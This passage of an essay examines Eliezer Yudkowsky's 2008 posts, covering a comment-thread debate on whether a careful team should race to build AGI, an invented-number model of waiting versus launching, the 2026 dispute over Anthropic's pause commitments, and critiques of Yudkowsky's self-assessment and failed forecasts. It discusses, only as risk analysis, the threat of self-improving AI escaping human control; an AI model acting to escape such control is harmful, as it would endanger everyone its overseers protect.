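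Phil Goetz thought the argument resembled Pascal's wager, which holds that one should be a Christian because an infinite reward, multiplied by any probability above zero, outweighs any finite loss. He suggested that destroying the universe is likewise so bad that avoiding it outweighs everything else, whatever the odds. Nick Tarleton replied that the wager fails for reasons that don't apply to AI. Pascal gives no strong reason to think the Christian God much more probable than a god who saves only non-Christians, and anyone who accepts such reasoning can be exploited by whoever promises the largest reward. Carl Shulman added that the odds do matter, because other dangers compete for the same money. Asteroids could also cause extinction, and there are clear ways to spend money on reducing that risk, so if the danger from AI were small enough, the money should go to reducing the asteroid risk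 instead.

Shulman's reply is better because it shows that a person can take extinction very seriously and still ask how likely it is. Yudkowsky thought a careless launch would almost certainly be fatal, so he was not relying on a tiny probability. Goetz's comparison applies only to someone who thinks the danger is remote and wants everyone to stop anyway.

### The race objection

Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, made the most important objection in the thread. He understood Yudkowsky's strategy to be solving Friendliness first and then building a powerful AGI. Legg thought anyone working without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that waited for the solution would probably not be first.

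Yudkowsky replied that the two problems can't be separated, because Friendly AI is AGI with the unstable designs crossed out. He wrote that "Do the right thing" is not a module that someone can add. Legg answered that his point still held, because a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer permitted methods was unlikely to finish first, and therefore unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Most AI researchers he talked to thought that worrying about AGI safety was "nuts". If one of them was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, Legg would prefer a machine that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. He advised making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because that was likely to be the one that mattered.

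Nesov thought that partial safety of this kind was worth almost nothing. He compared it to knowing 100 bits of a 150-bit key, where finding ten more at the last minute is useless without the remaining forty. A random guess at the missing 50 bits succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ tries. The extra ten bits improve the odds a thousandfold, to about one in 10¹², which is still negligible. If safety works like this, Legg's preference for the less dangerous machine is correct but makes no practical difference, whereas his advice could save everyone if safety comes by degrees. Neither man had evidence about which was true, but their positions ended closer together than they began. Nesov had no objection to working on the leading project's design, provided that the project halted its launch until someone had solved the whole problem.

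The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, objected that an AI Yudkowsky coded that day would already be more likely to be Friendly than one from a rival who had never considered Friendliness. Yvain argued that Yudkowsky should therefore keep researching until the last moment at which he could still win, and then launch. Since Yudkowsky evidently planned to continue until he was satisfied, Yvain inferred that he must have a lot of contempt for his competitors.

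Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He guessed that nobody could become much more capable than he had been in 2000 and still charge ahead without regard for safety, or much more capable than he had been in 2002 and still rely on imprecise plans for Friendly AI. He admitted that he was generalizing from himself alone. He thought people who stayed careless would lose years to vague and wasteful methods, and he called this hope the last thread on which "our doom now hangs".

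This reasoning was weak. As a later commenter, William Quixote, pointed out, capable people may be more willing to risk other people's lives, as oil executives seem to be, or may work for an institution that pushes them into it. Yudkowsky assumed that ability would cure everyone of a flaw he had found in his own reasoning. His main answer to Legg was also psychological. He said that a researcher should in theory be able to watch both the problem and the rivals, but that in practice nobody sees how hard the problem is until they stop thinking about the rivals. This doesn't help anyone decide when to launch, though it may be good advice for doing research.

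### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose that a careful team could launch now with a 0.02 chance of safety, while a rival's launch would have a 0.001 chance. If the team waits, it has a 20 per cent chance of still being first. Suppose too that the first launch decides everything. If waiting raises the team's own chance of safety to s, humanity's chance of survival is

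0.2 × s + 0.8 × 0.001.

If s is 0.5, this comes to about 0.10, five times better than launching now. If s is only 0.05, it comes to about 0.011, and the team should have launched. The break-even value of s is 0.096, so waiting has to make the team's design almost five times safer. When the rival's chance is close to zero, a team with a one-in-five chance of still being first needs a fivefold improvement, and one with a one-in-ten chance needs a tenfold improvement. Whether to wait therefore depends on how fast knowledge of safety grows compared with how fast the lead disappears.

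Legg thought the chance of being first was very small. If it is 1 per cent, waiting for even a perfect design gives a survival chance of about 0.011, below the 0.02 from launching now, so the team should launch now. Nesov would have denied that the team had a 0.02 chance. If its hasty launch would be no safer than the rival's, at 0.001, then any improvement in the design justifies waiting, because losing the race would leave survival no less likely than launching hastily.

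The team could also improve the rival's design, as Legg's advice suggests. Suppose waiting raises the chance that the team's own design is safe to only 0.05, but the team shares its results and the rival's chance rises from 0.001 to 0.03. The chance of survival is then 0.034, which is better than launching now. A commenter called Kingreaper similarly suggested two years later that one group's solution to Friendliness might be combined with another group's AGI.

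The calculation also shows what Yudkowsky got right about ignorance. Eliezer2001 would not have entered 0.02 for his own launch. If he had entered 0.9, the calculation would have favored going ahead at full speed, because waiting could never have given him more than about 0.2. A rule against launching without positive knowledge protects people from their own confidence in that first number. But the value of s is also a guess, and Yudkowsky had no better grounds for expecting theory to raise it quickly.

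### The race since 2010

Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, which gave him a chance to influence the first powerful AGI from the inside. The company also became a strong competitor in the race to build AGI.

Yudkowsky now wants to stop the race with an international halt that binds every developer, which he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn that capable companies are heading for disaster, which shows that he no longer trusts ability to make people careful. Under an international halt, no rival could launch, so waiting is better as soon as s exceeds 0.02.

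However, the chance that the halt holds then replaces the chance of being first. If s reaches 0.5, waiting is the better choice even if the halt has only a 4 per cent chance of holding, but if s reaches only 0.05, the halt needs a chance of about 39 per cent. Yudkowsky used to think the odds were poor. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he mentioned having written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, and said that Earth "was never going to go down that route". He can consistently ask for something he doesn't expect to get, but the case for one company stopping early depends on what the others will do.

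That question is now the subject of a public dispute about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories, who include Soares, charge that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the organizers also object that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

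Anthropic's defence resembles Yvain's and Legg's arguments from 2008. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. In its February announcement of the change, Anthropic also says that its original policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. In the worked example, that would count as raising the rival's chance of safety. In June, Anthropic proposed a temporary worldwide suspension of frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) says this condition is widely seen as almost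 impossible to meet soon.

Shulman had granted in 2008 that this type of argument is "not wrong", but warned that it goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. Any laboratory can call itself the careful one, and each one that speeds up gives the others a reason to do the same, so a team's chance of being first depends partly on its own behaviour. Anthropic's reasoning also holds only if its own launch would be much safer than a rival's. Otherwise, Nesov's reply to Legg applies, and there is no point in getting there faster.

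## Self-assessment in "The Level Above Mine" and the charge of self-mythologizing

Developers who believe they are more careful than their rivals have to judge their own ability. Yudkowsky publicly judged his own in *The Level Above Mine*.

### Jaynes and Conway

In the version on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls lending his copy of Jaynes's book to a friend, Mike Li. After reading some of it, Li said that Jaynes was like "a thousand-year-old vampire". Yudkowsky understood the comparison, because vampires in fantasy fiction grow stronger with age. He had enjoyed mathematical proofs before, but Jaynes's were the first that made their author seem formidable to him. He asked whether Li got the same sense from Yudkowsky himself, and Li, a little awkwardly, said no.

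Yudkowsky had not expected a yes. He hoped to master AI as completely as Jaynes had mastered probability, but admitted that he had not yet mastered any subject that thoroughly. Although he could argue forcefully in his own field, he could not settle a question just by writing out the equations.

Yudkowsky asked another friend, Marcello Herreshoff, a harder question, whether anyone had struck Herreshoff as substantially more intelligent by nature than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named John Conway, the mathematician who invented the Game of Life, whom he had met at a summer mathematics camp. Yudkowsky considers three explanations. Herreshoff may never have seen Yudkowsky work on a subject that Yudkowsky knew as thoroughly as Conway knew mathematics. Conway's gifts may be specialized, so that he would do less well at AI research. Or Conway may be better in every respect, in which case a young Conway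 who learned the basics would soon solve problems that had held Yudkowsky up for years. Yudkowsky adds a sadder possibility, that he had the talent but wasted too much of his youth on other things and would hit "a brick wall at 40".

Herreshoff's answer is consistent with all of these explanations, because he was impressed by Conway's work on a mathematics problem, and Conway would have excelled at that under any of them. But a later comment under the post quotes Herreshoff as saying that Yudkowsky was "head and shoulders above Conway" in philosophical intuition. If the quotation is accurate, Herreshoff did not think Conway was better in every respect. Philosophical intuition is harder to check than mathematics, though, and people easily see it in those they agree with.

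The worry about turning 40 had less support. Yudkowsky told readers that his father had changed at that age. One reader pointed out that Conway had passed 40 before Herreshoff was born, and so was well past the supposed threshold when they met.

### What is a level?

Yudkowsky thinks people can't tell apart levels of ability that are too far above their own. He recalls a stranger earnestly telling him that he was really bright and ought to go to college. He suggests that everyone more than about one standard deviation above the observer may start to blur together, but calls this a "cool-sounding wild guess".

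If the guess is right, a compliment is better evidence of ability when it comes from a more able judge. Suppose ability follows a bell curve. A judge who is one standard deviation above average can rank people up to two above, but she can't distinguish among those beyond that limit, who are about one person in 44. A judge who is three standard deviations above average can rank people up to four above, and only about one person in 32,000 is beyond that. Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion in the comments, where he said that many people called him the brightest person they knew, but few of them also knew John Conway.

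Yudkowsky could still recognize that Jaynes was above him. A hiker in a valley can see that two peaks are higher than she is without knowing which is taller. People can also follow a correction they would not have found themselves. Yudkowsky recalled that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had corrected his mistake about Gödel's theorem, long after he thought he had finished with the subject. But the blurring would prevent him from measuring the distance. Jaynes might be one level above him or five, so Yudkowsky had no good grounds for calling Jaynes's level "the" level above his.

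Yudkowsky also used "level" to mean several different things. He meant mastery of a subject when writing about Jaynes and native talent when writing about Conway. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, the follow-up post, he placed evolution six levels below a human engineer. A commenter asked how this fit with his view that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on any scale that includes all possible minds. Yudkowsky replied that he had estimated how many years of evolution an engineer could match in one year. A billion seemed too many and a million about right, so each level was apparently a factor of ten. He added that this was not the kind of level that separated him from Jaynes.

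The two claims about human ability are compatible, because a small difference between brains can produce a large difference in what people achieve. But "level" then has no fixed unit. When Michael Vassar ranked creationists by level in the same discussion, Ben Goertzel asked whether he meant IQ, accomplishments or "Degree of agreement with your belief system?"

Robin Hanson, who shared the blog with Yudkowsky, raised the related problem that eminent people might seem brighter to Yudkowsky only because he judged intelligence by the same cues as the people who had promoted them. Yudkowsky accepted the logic but doubted that it explained much, since he had judged some of these people by talking about mathematics with them. That is a reasonable answer for mathematics, where mistakes are easy to see, but he had no comparable check for insight into AI.

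### Mathematics, effort and philosophy

At the end of the post, Yudkowsky refuses to console himself with the thought that he could do important work without being as brilliant as Jaynes or Conway. He says only that this is "not how it works", and several readers wanted to know how it does work.

Hanson told Yudkowsky that his faith in mathematics was misplaced. In Hanson's view, mathematical talent has little to do with achievement in other fields, and sharpening it takes time away from thinking about other things. Yudkowsky replied that his own next problems would need more mathematics than he had used so far. He did not mean mathematics as advanced as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Jaynes had not needed that either. He agreed that anyone who studied mathematics to look impressive would learn the wrong kind.

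A reader called Kragen said the consolation Yudkowsky rejected sounded like the advice of the mathematician Richard Hamming, who argued in his talk *You and Your Research* that people of ordinary brilliance can do important work. Yudkowsky answered that it is easy to stress effort "if you happen to be Hamming", just as a poker player who can afford a high-stakes ante can say that the ante hardly matters and that what counts is how you play. This is a fair warning about taking advice from successful people, but it undercuts his own worry. An ante is a minimum, and a player who can pay it gains nothing from being richer. If AI research works that way, what matters is whether Yudkowsky has enough talent, and knowing that Conway has more doesn't settle that. Another commenter made much the same point, telling Yudkowsky that he was already bright enough for luck, money and contacts to matter more.

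Years later the cryptographer Wei Dai asked whether Yudkowsky still thought he needed more mathematics. The main obstacles to Friendly AI seemed philosophical to Dai, because most of the time nobody knew how to approach the problem. One example was how to tell moral progress from moral error. Dai also warned that cryptographers had often discovered years later that their formal definitions of "security" were wrong, even with hundreds of researchers attacking one another's ideas.

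Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should formalize Friendliness alone and said the team would probably want a first-rate cryptographer. But he considered that work separate from philosophy, and he expected several of Dai's philosophical puzzles to look obvious once someone had solved them. He made an exception for moral progress, where it would be unusually hard to tell whether a solution was right. Dai replied that nobody can finish the concepts first and then hand them to mathematicians, because the available mathematics limits which concepts are usable.

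If Dai was right, Yudkowsky had compared himself with Conway on an ability that was not the scarcest one. Given Herreshoff's remark about philosophical intuition, this view is more flattering to Yudkowsky than the post was. It is also harder to verify, since philosophy has no equivalent of a finished proof.

### The test of humility

Yudkowsky asks whether he has really accepted that Conway might be better in every respect. He thinks he has, because he has acted on it. He was writing partly for "some younger mind" who might overtake him, and he wanted to leave that person a record of his successes and warnings about his mistakes. He also cites giving up his theories when they fell short of Jaynes's standard. He says a modest manner is easy to adopt, and that he had known too many people who answered a counterargument by agreeing that they could be wrong and then did what they had already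 planned.

It is a good test, but some of his actions are stronger evidence than others. An action is evidence that someone has accepted an unwelcome possibility only if a person who had not accepted it would be less likely to act that way. Suppose nine in ten people who had accepted it would take some action. If only one in ten of the others would, seeing the action multiplies the odds of acceptance by nine. If six in ten of the others would, the odds rise by only half. Writing for gifted young readers is close to the second case, because a man certain of his own genius might also do it in the hope that they would join his institute or give it money. Abandoning years of work is much stronger evidence.

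Acting on a doubt shows that the doubt is sincere, but not that the self-assessment is accurate. Under *Above-Average AI Scientists*, one commenter proposed rating AGI researchers by intelligence × precision ÷ their own estimate of their precision, and thought Yudkowsky would score low. This formula rewards false modesty, because people who put their precision at half its true value get twice the score they would get for an accurate estimate. Another commenter suggested dividing intelligence by 1 plus the gap between real and estimated precision, which penalizes misjudgment in either direction. That formula is better, but using it would require a record of how often Yudkowsky had been right.

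### Candour or myth

All three posts can be read as unusually candid. Yudkowsky describes particular mistakes, explains the reasoning that led to them and says what he did differently afterwards. The book presents the sequence as an illustration of how irrational belief works, using Yudkowsky as the example. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he also refuses to flatter himself that he had almost destroyed the world.

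The essays can also be read as a conversion story in which a gifted young man pursues a false ideal, sees the truth in a single moment and begins again under a stricter discipline, with the lives of six billion people at stake. He compares himself to Jaynes and Conway, which is flattering even when he ranks himself below them. In response, one reader called him "inhumanly genius", and another, who said he had met Daniel Dennett, Marvin Minsky and Steven Pinker, ranked Yudkowsky above all three. Yudkowsky thanked his admirers and said such remarks gave him the courage to keep going.

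Other readers were less impressed. One considered Yudkowsky roughly his equal. Jef Allbright, who had followed Yudkowsky since 1996 and had managed teams of PhDs for twenty years, put him near the top but not at it, and said that his "(sheltered) arrogance has always stood out". By Yudkowsky's own rule about blurring, the most extravagant praise is weak evidence of how able he was.

Another reader predicted that Yudkowsky would be embarrassed by these posts in a few years, as he already was by older ones, and listed some of his former claims. One was that a logical paradox would send an AI haywire. Yudkowsky said he would be shocked to learn that he had ever claimed this. A reply cited the relevant headings in a 1998 text on AI design. If the citation is right, he had forgotten one of his errors, which suggests that the memoirs are incomplete but is not evidence that they are dishonest. The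 predicted embarrassment had not come by 2015, when the posts reappeared in the book.

The comments also contain evidence against the charge of self-mythologizing. Yudkowsky wrote that, if he remembered correctly, he did not understand Jaynes's level until he had learned to think of intelligence as a natural process. That suggests that Jaynes impressed him after his insight of 2002, though he may have opened the book earlier. Someone trying to create a myth about himself would have had good reason to say that the book caused his conversion.

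In 2010 the LessWrong contributor multifoliaterose argued that Yudkowsky seemed to regard himself as close to the most important person in history, and that nobody could have good reason to believe this of themselves before visibly changing the world's fate. Some of the evidence was indirect, such as Yudkowsky's failure to answer an earlier challenge. Another reader then pointed to *The Level Above Mine*. The critic found it reassuring and added a note that it had significantly lowered their confidence in the charge, so they treated the post as evidence of self-doubt. Yudkowsky replied that he did not see himself as the protagonist, because "the world is not a story". In 2014 multifoliaterose regretted the essay's tone and said that its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

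Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, asked LessWrong's readers in 2012 what to do about its reputation for arrogance. Many said that the institute should publish technical results, since grand claims are easier to accept from people with visible achievements. Readers also attributed a claim to "world-class mathematical ability" to Yudkowsky. The institute's side could not trace the claim and answered that he was very good at mathematics but "not Terence Tao". One commenter concluded that his legend had outgrown him, so admirers had created some of the myth.

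More recent criticism is harsher but has less to do with these posts. Watkins (2025), in the *New Statesman* profile *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, mocks an autobiography in which Yudkowsky recounts outsmarting his teachers, but the profile does not discuss the three posts. It also wrongly places the founding of LessWrong before that of the Singularity Institute. Its most relevant idea, taken from the literary critic Frank Kermode, is that people tell stories about the end of the world to give history the shape of a plot. The 2008 posts do have a plot, but a true account of changing one's mind will also have a before and an after, so the shape alone doesn't show that Yudkowsky invented anything.

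The two readings are compatible. Yudkowsky's account of his reasoning is detailed enough for readers to test, and several did. The drama is mostly in his framing, which probably helped him attract the young readers he wanted.

### How much should past failures count?

Cormac, a commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, asked how much, "in Bayesian terms", Yudkowsky's gross past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Cormac added that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. Yudkowsky's reply about his stricter methods meets his own test of humility but doesn't answer the question, since someone can adopt such methods and still be too sure of the results.

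In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom no more weight than the estimate of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time. He cited two clearly failed predictions. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, his institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

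Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that could reprogram itself. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data. Both have since been central to progress in AI, so Garfinkel's criticism has held up well here, though it doesn't settle how suddenly AI might improve once it can do AI research itself. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive and put too much weight on the coherence arguments about goals. Yudkowsky's defenders still accept both sets of arguments, so Garfinkel could not count these as errors without first winning the debate over the arguments themselves.

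Garfinkel's final charge is that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes explains why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI but does not deal with his failed forecasts. That is true of these three posts. Yudkowsky admits that he had a dangerous plan and understood intelligence poorly, but he does not ask why he had expected nanotechnology or superintelligence so soon.

Garfinkel labelled his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. A reader of *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, his notice on LessWrong, asked why he would publish something he knew to be misleading. Garfinkel later explained that he had chosen the examples that came to mind first. He had meant to present them as the beliefs that guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realized that he could not defend that description. He called it a significant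 oversight not to have said so. He also granted that his main conclusion needed more support and said he might drop the coherence example. But he still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

One defender compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, and noted that Yudkowsky had long since disowned his early views and that the institute had called its 2001 date "only a guess" that depended on funding. Garfinkel replied that few people devote years of their careers to the thesis of a school essay. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker is different from having reliable probabilities. He was right to separate the two, although originality is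 still a good reason to read someone's arguments.

The defence closest to the spirit of the memoirs is that a person who visibly learns from a mistake becomes less likely to repeat it. A simple model shows how far this defence can go. Suppose half of all forecasters are right in 80 per cent of their bold predictions and the other half in 20 per cent. A stranger's next bold prediction then has a 50 per cent chance of being right. That chance falls to 32 per cent after one clear miss and to about 24 per cent after two. If there is an even chance that, after two misses, the forecaster has changed his methods so completely that his old record is irrelevant, the chance rises to about 37 per cent. Certainty that he had changed would raise it only to 50 per cent, the same as for a stranger.

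To do better than that, Yudkowsky would need later successes, or evidence that people who confess their errors are more reliable than average. The numbers are invented, and two misses that came from the same youthful outlook should count as less than two independent ones. But as a rough answer to Cormac, the model implies that past failures should have lowered Yudkowsky's confidence considerably, and that admitting them restored only part of the loss.

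The size of the discount matters to anyone who relies on Yudkowsky's probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases. He had heard that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing everyone at 99.99 per cent. If that is right, the work matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, it matters in more than half of futures. Ngo replied that people should borrow Yudkowsky's general picture, corrected for overconfidence, and not his exact numbers.

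Yudkowsky eventually discussed his failed forecasts in a 2021 dialogue on AI timelines. He quotes his estimates from 1999, which put superintelligence in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He says that almost nobody was attaching probabilities to such predictions then, and that he had not yet read the research on biased judgment. He also objects to what he calls the "Argument From Reckless Youth", in which someone who has made a mistake assumes that nobody else could do better.

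That objection applies to part of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where Yudkowsky supports his suspicion of researchers who fear losing the race by saying that he "used to say things like that." His past shows that someone can make the race argument for bad reasons, but he can't tell from it whether Shane Legg was doing so.
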